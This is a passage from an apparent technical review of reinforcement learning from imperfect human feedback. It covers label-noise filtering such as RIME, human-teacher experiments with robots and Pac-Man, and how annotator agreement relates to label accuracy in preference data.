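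PEBBLE, the better of the two algorithms, lets the robot explore on its own before the teacher answers any questions, and became the basis for many later methods. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added a filter for false labels. For each label, RIME calculates −ln of the probability that its current reward model gives to the recorded choice. A low value means the label fits the model, and RIME trains on it. A value above 6.9 means the model gave the recorded choice less than one chance in 1,000, and RIME reverses the label before using it. It leaves out labels with values in between. The limit for accepting labels starts lenient and tightens during training. The method relies on the common observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise odd examples later.

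Cheng and colleagues tested both methods with all of these scripted teachers except the random one, and raised the mistaken teacher's error rate to as much as 30%. The scores below are total true reward per episode, with a maximum of 1,000. Walker is a two-legged robot.

| Scripted teacher | Walker, PEBBLE | Walker, RIME | Quadruped, PEBBLE | Quadruped, RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 877 | 959 | 620 | 678 |
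| Ties | 931 | 955 | 743 | 784 |
| Skips | 904 | 951 | 776 | 756 |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 952 | 623 | 688 |
| 30% reversed | 431 | 741 | 125 | 301 |

Reversed labels did far more damage than the other faults in the table, and RIME recovered part of the loss. Simpler defences had mixed results at this error rate. Dropping the worst-fitting labels raised PEBBLE's score on Walker from 431 to 572, but label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, left it almost unchanged at 425.

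More labels also helped. With 500 labels on Walker, RIME scored 909, 806 and 493 at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Doubling the labels at 30% raised the score to 741. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, the success rate with 10,000 labels fell from 92% at a flip rate of 20% to 39% at 30%, and doubling the labels raised it to 80%. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, going from 20% to 30% requires 2.25 times as many labels, so doubling them should recover most of the loss, and it did in both tasks. The rule comes from proofs about other algorithms, so these results are only rough support for it.

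### Errors that depend on the clips

The mistaken teacher is equally likely to err on every comparison, but a person is more likely to err when two clips look alike or when an important detail is hard to see. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated teachers whose errors depend on the content of the clips, with overall flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

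Some of these teachers make mistakes when the two clips are close together, with distance measured either directly or between a neural network's compressed summaries of the clips. Another makes mistakes when the clips differ greatly in the force applied at the robot's joints, on the theory that violent movement is hard to judge. A third kind makes mistakes on the comparisons the learner's reward model is least certain about, so it gets different comparisons wrong as the learner changes. Three mixed teachers each combine this uncertainty-based kind with one of the others. An adversarial teacher uses the correct answers to place false labels where they best fit the reward model's predictions.

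The table gives RIME's average scores on HalfCheetah, a running robot, over five runs.

| Where the false labels fall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (uniform) | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Clips with similar summaries | 601 | 532 | 369 | 212 |
| Clips with very different joint forces | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Model uncertain | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
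| Similar clips, model uncertain | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Similar summaries, model uncertain | 569 | 410 | 433 | 251 |
| Different joint forces, model uncertain | 522 | 497 | 403 | 79 |
| Adversarial | 565 | 531 | 408 | 26 |

Errors on uncertain comparisons harm RIME so much because its filter can't distinguish them from correct labels. When the reward model rates both clips as equally likely to be preferred, a false label has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, the same as a correct one and only a tenth of the level at which RIME reverses labels. The false label enters the training data, pulls the model the wrong way, and makes later correct labels look suspicious. PEBBLE has no filter, and on HalfCheetah it scored slightly higher with the teacher that erred on similar, uncertain clips than with uniform errors at all four error rates. With that teacher at a 40% error rate, PEBBLE scored 280 and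 RIME scored zero.

Across the three walking and running tasks, the structured errors led to lower scores than uniform errors in 65 of 96 comparisons: 30 of 32 on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and 11 of 32 on Walker. In three robot-arm tasks, at an error rate of 10%, all the structured errors tested did more harm than uniform ones. At higher rates, errors tied to large differences in movement were often easier to handle, perhaps because they follow a pattern the filter can detect.

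These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. In each task and at each rate, all eight structured teachers are compared with the same uniform baseline of five runs, so a lucky baseline makes all eight look harmful. On Quadruped at 10%, the baseline averaged 575 with a standard deviation of 270, and one of the eight teachers counted as more harmful scored 568. Li and colleagues also tuned one teacher's mix of joint forces and uncertainty separately for each task and rate, which exaggerates that teacher's effect relative to an untuned baseline. The collapses on HalfCheetah at 40% are much too large to explain in this way.

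Li and colleagues tested four algorithms, PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME, of which only RIME tries to filter out false labels. They left out TREND, a newer filtering method, because its code was not public. SURF often did worst, plausibly because it uses its reward model to generate extra labels and so multiplies the errors. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped, although Li and colleagues treat the results as a sign that filtering fails.

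RIME's results with uniform errors also differ between the two papers. On Walker, with 1,000 labels and 30% uniform flips, Li and colleagues measured a score of 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE. Cheng and colleagues had measured 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE under nominally the same conditions. On HalfCheetah, RIME did no better than PEBBLE even in Cheng and colleagues' own tests. The structure of the errors therefore does not explain all of RIME's poor results.

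Structured errors can also do less harm than uniform ones. Li and colleagues had image-reading language models of three sizes choose between pictures of a pole balanced on a cart. The smallest model was wrong 46% of the time, but the learner trained on its choices scored −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform errors at the same rate (scores closer to zero are better). Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical pictures, where a wrong answer hardly matters. The middle-sized model was wrong only 7% of the time, but its learner scored −158, worse than the −22 for uniform errors. The larger models had only one run each, so the middle-sized model's result may be chance.

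Errors are much easier to handle when the learner has information about where a teacher is weak. In a further test on the Walker task, Li and colleagues told the learner that the false labels were on comparisons of similar clips, and how many false labels there were, and it left out the most suspect comparisons. This consistently outperformed RIME alone. Methods that estimate reliability during training face the problem of how to obtain this information.

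### Wrong advice that the learner reuses

Some learners save effort by storing a teacher's advice and reusing it in similar situations. This can turn a random error into a systematic one, because the learner repeats the mistake wherever the stored advice seems relevant.

In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) used trained programs as advisors that recommended an action about half the time. Their learner stores each recommendation with a neural network's summary of the last 16 states. When no advice arrives, it finds up to five stored situations that closely match the current one and takes a majority vote of their actions, or an average if the actions are continuous. It follows the result 80% of the time at first, and less often as training goes on.

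How often a learner reuses advice depends heavily on which states count as similar. In a pole-balancing task, a learner that required an exact match reused advice 18 times on average. An older method that sorts states into a few groups reused it about 6,000 times, and the new method about 28,000 times. On Ant, a four-legged robot whose state has 105 numbers, exact matches never occurred. The older method reused advice 142,000 times there, but it sorted states into only two groups, so it could apply advice for one posture to a very different one.

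With a fully accurate advisor, the new method learned faster than the others early in training, especially on Ant. When Liang and Cruz lowered the advisor's accuracy to 90% on Ant, the method remained sensitive to wrong advice, much like the others. Ant's actions are continuous, so the learner averages five pieces of advice instead of taking a majority vote, which helps to explain this sensitivity. If errors are independent, a majority vote would be right 99% of the time, but there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five pieces is wrong and shifts the average. Checking how far the five actions disagree can reject some bad averages, but it doesn't detect errors that agree with one another.

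Reusing advice caused problems even when all the advice was correct. In a continuous version of the balancing task, the new method's performance fell later in training, probably because the learner kept applying old advice to situations it didn't fit. On Ant, a looser standard of similarity sped up early learning but then kept the learner from settling on a good policy. A teacher's accuracy when giving advice is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the advice the learner eventually acts on.

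### How closely the scripts resemble people

Experiments with a scripted teacher show how a method behaves under the errors programmed into the teacher. RIME's results with uniform flips are good evidence that its filter removes such flips, but only data from people can show whether human errors are uniform.

Some researchers have collected such evidence and still tested their algorithms with perfect teachers. For *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips of a robot arm opening a window, and found that they usually preferred clips from later in the task. This preference may be reasonable, because pulling the handle is closer to success than reaching for it, but a comparison between the two stages gives little information about which way of reaching is better. Their method therefore selects pairs of clips from the same stage. With 2,000 comparisons, it opened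 a door 78% of the time, against 29% for PEBBLE. The teacher in that test was a script that always chose the clip with more true reward, so the result doesn't show how the method copes with the mistakes people make when comparing clips from the same stage.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) compared scripted and human ratings in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. The script sorted clips into grades by their true reward. Eight people who also graded clips used from 4 to 12 grades, sometimes put only one clip in a grade, and often gave different grades to clips with similar true rewards. Even so, the researchers' algorithm did only slightly worse with the human ratings than with the scripted ones. This result is encouraging for the use of simulated teachers, but it covers only one algorithm and two simple robots. They also cite a review of work on preference learning from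 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves.

In a small trial by Cheng and colleagues, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. They disagreed with an expert's scoring formula on nearly 40% of the comparisons, about four times the error rate of the mistaken teacher in *B-Pref*. If every comparison had been equally likely to be mislabeled, the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule implies that the 100 labels would have been as informative as about four correct ones, which seems far too few to teach a backflip. Yet with RIME, the robot learned to do several in a row. The students' errors probably fell mostly on pairs where the choice hardly mattered, or reflected a different but workable idea of a good backflip.

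## Experiments with human teachers

A simulated teacher uses the "right" and "wrong" buttons exactly as the experimenter intends, but people also press "right" to encourage a learner or to suggest what it should do next. They also stop giving feedback once the learner seems to have understood.

### Cobot and the kitchen robot

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based social world online. Charles Isbell and colleagues let anyone there reward or punish it for its actions, such as proposing a topic or starting a word game, and it learned a separate policy for each user. Over five months, 254 people gave feedback on about 3,200 of its 63,000 actions. Most soon lost interest, and 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. The most active trainer gave feedback 594 times. She clearly liked one kind of word game, and Cobot learned to choose it for her 99% of the time.

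Cobot's average reward still fell over the five months because people's tastes changed and satisfied users stopped rewarding it. The drop was therefore not good evidence that Cobot was getting worse.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. They could use a mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could attach it to an object such as the bowl. All but one person taught the task successfully. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many people used the object rewards to suggest what to do next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had last used. Fifteen rewarded a bowl or tray that was still empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up.

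The robot used ordinary Q-learning, which credits a reward to the robot's last action. If a person gave a hint about the bowl just after the robot put down the spoon, the robot was rewarded for putting down the spoon. People are likely to give the same hints at the same points in the recipe, so these errors may not average out.

On average, 70% of the rewards were positive. Most people already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, so the robot's improvement doesn't fully explain this. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on punishment because it had no visible effect. A later study, cited by Cederborg and colleagues, supports the first explanation. When people had a separate button for encouragement, they were less likely to use the feedback button for it, and the robot learned better.

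People also gave feedback more often as the session went on. The researchers had expected the opposite, which is what happened with Cobot. In interviews, people said they had realised that their feedback was working. The feedback likelihood L therefore depends partly on what the teacher believes about the learner. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the project, recommends making the robot's intentions visible, for example by having it look at the object it is about to use.

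### Late and early feedback

Algorithms allow for people's reaction time, usually 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, in different ways. In their robot trial, MacGlashan and colleagues had COACH assume a delay of six decisions, or 0.2 seconds. Credit fell by 5% for each decision before that, so an action 0.8 seconds before the button press got about 40% as much credit as one 0.2 seconds before it. They had TAMER divide the credit evenly over the whole range of reaction times. Both methods usually credit the right action, but they also credit the actions just before and after it.

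The delay in human feedback varies with the person's concentration and the difficulty of the situation, which makes it harder to correct than a constant delay. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) modelled this variation with random delays and found that feedback could do more harm than good when the learner treated it as immediate. The paper's own algorithm assumes a distribution of delays, and it still worked when the actual distribution was different. However, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, warns that a wrong assumption about delay can greatly affect performance. It also notes that some feedback comes early. For example, a person may signal "wrong" just before a robot hits an obstacle, and a program that considers only past actions will attribute the signal to an earlier action.

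Another solution is to slow the learner down. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) asked people who had watched a game at different speeds how much time they needed to label every action correctly. Most wanted at least 1.5 seconds per action. Of those who had 1.5 seconds, 64% expected to label less accurately with 1 second. These answers are self-reported, not measurements of accuracy. If they are right, a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds is at least 45 times too fast for a person to judge each decision separately.

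### Pac-Man with 26 volunteers

In the first test of policy shaping with people, Cederborg and colleagues avoided the delay by making Pac-Man pause after each move. They recruited 26 volunteers on a university campus. Each volunteer played the game for five minutes, practised giving feedback on one video, and then judged two five-minute videos, each on a different board. Volunteers pressed "c" for a correct action and "b" for a bad one. The videos showed games the researchers had played, so all the volunteers judged the same moves. A simulated teacher also judged these moves, approving only those that matched one particular policy that always won.

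A Q-learning program then played 1,000 games with each set of labels. The researchers set its estimate of C to 0.7 for every teacher, without measuring how often the volunteers were right. The table gives the average score over these games.

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
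| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

With no instructions about silence, people gave labels that raised the score by 36 points on the first board and 59 on the second. The simulated teacher's labels raised it by 18 on each. The paper reports margins of error of about 1 and 4 points for the human scores, but it calculates them as if the 780 learning runs were independent, when only 26 people supplied the labels. Even if all the variation came from differences between people, the margins would be about 6 and 22 points, and people's labels would still have raised the score more than the simulated teacher's.

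People did better than the simulated teacher because they accepted several good strategies. The simulated teacher marked some winning moves as bad because its own policy would have chosen another. Its feedback was correct in dangerous positions, where only one move would escape the ghost. The researchers also used the formula that scores each action only from that action's labels, so approving two good moves didn't count against either. A script that recognised every winning move might have done as well as the volunteers or better.

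The scores measure how fast the program learned rather than how well it eventually played, because Q-learning always solved these boards in the end. The researchers collected all the feedback before learning began, so the volunteers couldn't respond to the learner's particular mistakes, and their standards couldn't shift as it improved. The experiment is good evidence that Advise can learn from ordinary people's judgements, but it is weak evidence about live teaching, where feedback is late and depends on what the learner has been doing.

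### The meaning of silence

The volunteers gave no feedback on about 30% of the moves. To find out what this silence meant, Cederborg and colleagues divided the volunteers into two groups of 13 and showed them the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked new. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and asked them to press "c" only when sure that a move was the best one. They told the other group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, and asked them to press "c" for any reasonably good move.

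Labels from the first group were about as useful as the simulated teacher's, while those from the second were almost as useful as before. Practice or tiredness can't easily explain the first group's drop, because both groups were watching the videos for the second time. The drop probably happened because the first group stopped pressing "c" for moves that were only good. If the learner ignored silence in this comparison, as the paper implies, it lost all of that approval.

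The researchers then changed how the learner interpreted silence. Counting it as "good" improved learning on both boards. It was the better choice even for the group that had been trying to use silence to mean "bad". (Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that the learner should match its interpretation to the instructions, which is not what the original paper found.)

People may naturally stay silent when they are satisfied, but the videos could also explain this result. When the researchers discarded the human labels and marked every move in the videos "good", the program learned better than when they marked every move "bad". The moves came from the researchers, who sometimes won, whereas a random player almost always dies. Counting silence as approval therefore partly meant copying the researchers' play. In a video of a beginner making random moves, the same rule would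 count many mistakes as good moves.

Teachers also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues report that Loftin and colleagues found in 2016 that some trainers mainly reward, some mainly punish, and some hardly respond. Their style depended partly on their experience of training pets. Loftin's algorithm, SABL, learns how often a trainer gives each kind of feedback, so it can interpret silence differently for different people.

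Some people give no feedback at all. In a virtual-reality experiment in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 4 of the 48 participants gave none, and the researchers excluded them. Excluding them was reasonable for comparing two feedback interfaces, but developers can't exclude that share of a product's users.

### The same step, praised and criticised

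MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour. They hired people online to train a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a yellow square that avoided green squares. After each step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In its first two walks, a "bad" dog went straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a long route, and a "good" dog took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the long route. The table shows how people rated the first step of that walk.

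| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 20 points in every group.

The results only partly support the theory that feedback measures advantage. People rated the step negatively after both "alright" and "good" behaviour, with no reliable difference between the two. The theory predicts a negative rating after "good" behaviour but one near zero after "alright" behaviour, when the step was no change. People may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with their goal as well as with its past behaviour. They may also have been annoyed that the dog, which followed a script, ignored their earlier criticism.

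The same researchers then tested COACH, the algorithm with a convergence proof for advantage feedback, on a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of them trained it with a game controller whose buttons gave feedback of +1, +4 and −1. COACH learned five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that combined several skills.

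One of the harder tasks was driving to the cylinder. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. For that button, COACH's trace faded by only 0.01% per decision, so after a ten-second drive even the first decision got 97% of the full credit. TAMER credited only decisions from the last fraction of a second, so it couldn't learn the whole route from one reward at the end.

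The trial shows that COACH can work on a real robot with a skilled trainer. It is weak evidence that COACH works better than TAMER with other trainers, because this trainer knew how COACH worked and used the teaching strategies it was designed for, and because the paper describes the outcomes without giving success rates over repeated trials.

### Advice with a chosen level of uncertainty

In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), the human teacher was again one of the researchers. The learner had to cross a 12-by-12 map to a goal without falling into holes. The teacher could see the whole map and rated either 10% or 5% of the squares on a scale from −2 to +2. A scripted teacher rated either every square or only the holes and the goal, which made up about 20% of the map.

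The program combined this advice with the learner's starting policy, which gave each of the four moves a probability of 25%. Dagenais and David call this policy shaping, but the advice changes the policy only once, before learning begins. The experimenters assigned the advice an uncertainty from 0 to 0.8. A rating of −2 reduces the probability of moving onto the rated square to zero when the uncertainty is 0, but only to about 22% when it is 0.8.

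The score is the number of times the learner reached the goal in 10,000 attempts, averaged over 30 runs. Without advice it was 698.

| Uncertainty | Person, 10% of squares | Person, 5% | Script, 20% | Script, all squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 | 9,915 | 9,900 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 | 8,949 | 9,686 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 | 5,216 | 7,974 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 | 2,178 | 5,094 |
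| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 | 524 | 1,503 |

A small amount of advice greatly improved scores when the program's uncertainty about the advice was low. At the highest uncertainty, the person's advice still gave higher average scores than no advice, while the script that rated 20% of the squares scored below the unadvised learner. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers report that advice made no significant difference at an uncertainty of 0.6 and above, even though one of the scores with human advice in that range was five times the unadvised score. Results must therefore have varied widely between runs.

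The experiment doesn't test how well the method copes with mistaken people. The adviser had complete information, so raising the uncertainty only made the program give less weight to advice that was presumably correct. Wrong advice could do serious damage at an uncertainty of 0, because a mistaken −2 would rule out a good move from the start. The paper also recommends that uncertain advisers give less advice, because scores with advice on 10% and 5% of the squares did not differ significantly at high uncertainty. This means only that the researchers detected no benefit from the extra advice, and they found no evidence that it did harm.

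### Labelling a robot's moves afterwards

DAgger's guarantee requires an expert who can say what the learner should have done in any situation it reaches. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested how well people can do this. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster on a table. Each student gave 20 demonstrations by driving the arm with a game controller, then continued teaching it in two ways. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations with the controller. In the other, which followed DAgger, they watched half-speed videos of the robot's 40 attempts and used a mouse to show how it should have moved.

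The robots that learned only from driving succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with DAgger about 40%. To find out why, the researchers asked five of the students to drive the arm and then label their own runs with the mouse. If the students had known what they would do in each situation, their labels should have matched their driving. The correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending or retracting it. Squared, these correlations mean that the labels accounted for about 36% of the variation in rotation but only 5% of the variation in extension.

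Labelling may be harder because the person doesn't see the effect of the move they suggest. The robot's early mistakes also put it in awkward positions that call for more complicated moves, which are harder for the person to label and for the robot to learn.

Random errors alone don't explain the result. The researchers also ran simulations on 100 small maps in which each label had a 30% chance of being replaced at random. With enough data and a flexible model, both DAgger and plain imitation overcame the errors and matched the simulated expert. With perfect labels and a simple model that couldn't fully copy the expert, DAgger did better than plain imitation. So the better method depends on the model as well as the teacher. A person who can drive a robot well but can't describe each movement will probably teach it more by driving it.

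### When people take over

Taking over the controls lets the person feel the robot respond, but the timing of a takeover is also unreliable. For *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues collected 100 videos in which a robot failed at a task. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have stepped in. More than half of each operator's marks differed by over a third of a second. The second operator was less consistent, with 13% of marks differing by more than 3.3 seconds. Differences in the robot's behaviour can't explain this variation, because each operator was judging the same videos each time.

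An algorithm that treats the moment of takeover as an exact sign of failure will often penalize the wrong action. *GAINS* still penalizes the step just before a takeover, but it learns a range of possible outcomes for each action, while a standard method learns only the average. It then chooses between actions by comparing the worse outcomes in each range, so it avoids actions that might lead to trouble.

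The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks and two real ones. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene, but a trained program supplied the corrective actions. On the real robots, people did both. After 35 to 60 minutes of training, *GAINS* could pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug over 90% of the time. On arranging boxes, the hardest simulated task with reported figures, it succeeded 94% of the time and clearly beat four other methods. On two easier simulated tasks, a method that imitates the corrections did about as well, probably because the program that supplied them was reliable.

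It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from handling inconsistent timing, because the researchers didn't compare consistent takeovers with inconsistent ones. On the box task, removing the cautious choice of actions lowered the success rate by 13%, and removing an adjustment that helps the program learn from rare, large rewards lowered it by 31%. That adjustment would be useful even if every takeover came at the right moment. Each result is an average of only three runs.

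### Small groups and short lessons

Small samples make some of these comparisons hard to interpret. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience of reinforcement learning tried two tools for comparing simulated robots. One, a new tool that let them compare groups of behaviours, produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, the new one would still win at least seven sessions about 17% of the time.

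The participants also tend to know more about machines than most users would. Laskey and colleagues recruited students who were familiar with robotics, and the virtual-reality study recruited staff from the two institutes that ran it. The people who taught the kitchen robot rated their experience with machine learning at a mean of 3.7 out of 7, which the researchers considered above average. The people hired online to train the virtual dog are probably closer to the general public, but no algorithm learned from their feedback.

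Most of the tasks were small enough to learn in one sitting. The Pac-Man volunteers judged each board for five minutes at a time, and users of the comparison tools gave 21 minutes of feedback with each tool. Twenty minutes is long enough to show that people react slowly or tend to praise, but too short to show how they behave once the novelty has worn off. Cobot's trainers gave feedback over five months, and even the most dedicated gave less as time went on.

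## Measurements of disagreement between human judges

A question such as which of two replies is more helpful usually has no answer key, so researchers can't directly measure C, the share of answers a judge gets right. They can ask two people the same questions and count how often they agree, but this agreement rate is not the same measure as C.

### Four measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It can be high by accident when one answer is much more common than the other. *Chance-corrected agreement* allows for this. The usual version for two judges is Cohen's kappa:

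κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, which is the agreement judges would reach if each kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them at random.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. The annotators for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, agreed 78.1% of the time on which of two responses they preferred and 75.8% of the time on whether a response had left out something relevant. But kappa was 0.61 for the preferences and only 0.12 for the omissions. Annotators marked omissions on 16.5% of responses, and two people who marked that many at random would agree 72% of the time. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and another accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was zero.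 A single rejection is too little to show whether two people would reject the same pairs, so the zero is not evidence that the annotators were careless.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of judges and to rating scales, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

*Self-agreement* is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again. *Agreement with a known answer* measures C directly, but it needs an answer key. For questions about a particular person's preferences, that person's own choice can serve as the key. In a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three outsiders predicted choices that the original participants had made in seven conversations. They were right between 50% (chance) and 72% of the time.

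### Agreement rates in preference data

Researchers on the first large projects to train language models on human comparisons measured how often judges agreed. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. For InstructGPT in 2022, the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled its helpfulness data only about 63% of the time.

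Recent studies find similar or greater disagreement, although their designs differ too much to rank them directly. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for each sample. All three agreed on 39% of the samples and all three differed on 8%, so a randomly chosen pair agreed about 57% of the time. Choosing labels uniformly at random would give 25% agreement. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

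Much of the disagreement can come from close calls. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and alpha was 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% raw agreement if each side wins equally often. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers had dropped a sixth annotator who agreed less with the others.

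Most datasets have too few labels per item to show how divided people are. If 90% of people favour one answer, three labels will still produce a split vote 27% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions and found that people were often closely divided.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had asked in the past, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so for 74% of the preferences they had first called strong and 59% of those they had called slight, though with so few comparisons, chance could explain the difference. The researchers still used only the strong preferences to test their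 model, which gives cleaner labels but leaves out the cases where people found it hard to choose.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two judges are each right with probability C and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

A = C² + (1 − C)²

Solving for C, and assuming that the judges are better than chance, gives

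C = ½ × (1 + √(2A − 1))

| Agreement | Disagreement | Implied C | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 43% | 0.687 | 31% |
| 63% | 37% | 0.755 | 25% |
| 73% | 27% | 0.839 | 16% |
| 76% | 24% | 0.861 | 14% |

Disagreement between two judges is higher than the error rate because either judge's mistake can cause it. In the first version of *ROPO*, a method for training on noisy preferences, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported agreement of 57–76% and concluded that 25–45% of the labels were noise, which is roughly the disagreement rate. If the two judges were equally accurate, that much disagreement would mean error rates of 14–31%.

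The mistake matters when planning how much data to collect. Under the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, an error rate of 43% requires 51 times as many labels as error-free labeling would, and an error rate of 31% requires about seven times as many.

Treating disagreement as error would be correct if one judge in each pair were always right. The comparisons in *ROPO* mix people, existing dataset labels and language models, so equal accuracy isn't a safe assumption either. For judges with different accuracies, C₁ and C₂, the formula becomes

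2A − 1 = (2C₁ − 1) × (2C₂ − 1)

The agreement rate alone can't determine how accurate each judge is. For example, at 57% agreement, if one judge is right 90% of the time, the other is right 59% of the time.

The same difficulty affects a better-known estimate. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of noisy preferences at 20–40%. It counts a label as noisy if it contradicts the truth, and experts' preferences can be used as the truth. If the experts also make mistakes, some of the measured noise comes from them. Only one entry in the paper's table of noise rates is for human labellers, at 19–37%, and the others are for AI judges and reward models.

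Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, because two judges who always make the same mistakes always agree, and the formula gives them perfect accuracy. The formula also assumes that there is a right answer. If 80% of people prefer one song and 20% another, two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time. The formula then gives C = 0.8, although nobody has made an error.

### Three psychiatrists

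*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that expert judges agree more than crowdworkers. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together. Each then rated the same 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and how clearly it set out the chatbot's limits.

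The three experts agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Averaging the three experts' scores raised the correlation to 0.56 at best.

Agreement was lowest on the chatbot's limits, where alpha was −0.20. A negative alpha means that the experts' scores for the same reply were further apart than scores drawn at random from the whole set. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while expert A's average was 3.8. In later interviews, C said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

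The experts clearly disagreed on principle about this quality. They also described different priorities. A looked first for possible harm, B asked whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Across all ratings, A scored higher than C 52% of the time and lower only 15% of the time. If these differences had been random errors around a common standard, the two percentages would have been roughly equal.

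Each expert rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was accidental. The interviews came after the ratings, so some explanations may be rationalisations. The paper also describes a score of 5 on the scales for potential harm as the best in one place and the most harmful in another, so its claim that C saw the most danger is uncertain.

A difference in strictness also lowers agreement on scores more than it lowers agreement on comparisons. If C always scored two points below A, they would still rank every pair of replies in the same order. Using comparisons wouldn't much improve agreement on the chatbot's limits, because C gave nearly all the replies the same score and so hardly ranked them.

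Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the experts disagreed most about the replies where safety was most important. Scores for replies about suicidal thoughts differed from the experts' average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. This 0.14-point difference is statistically significant but fairly small on a five-point scale.

### Labels that contradict the reward

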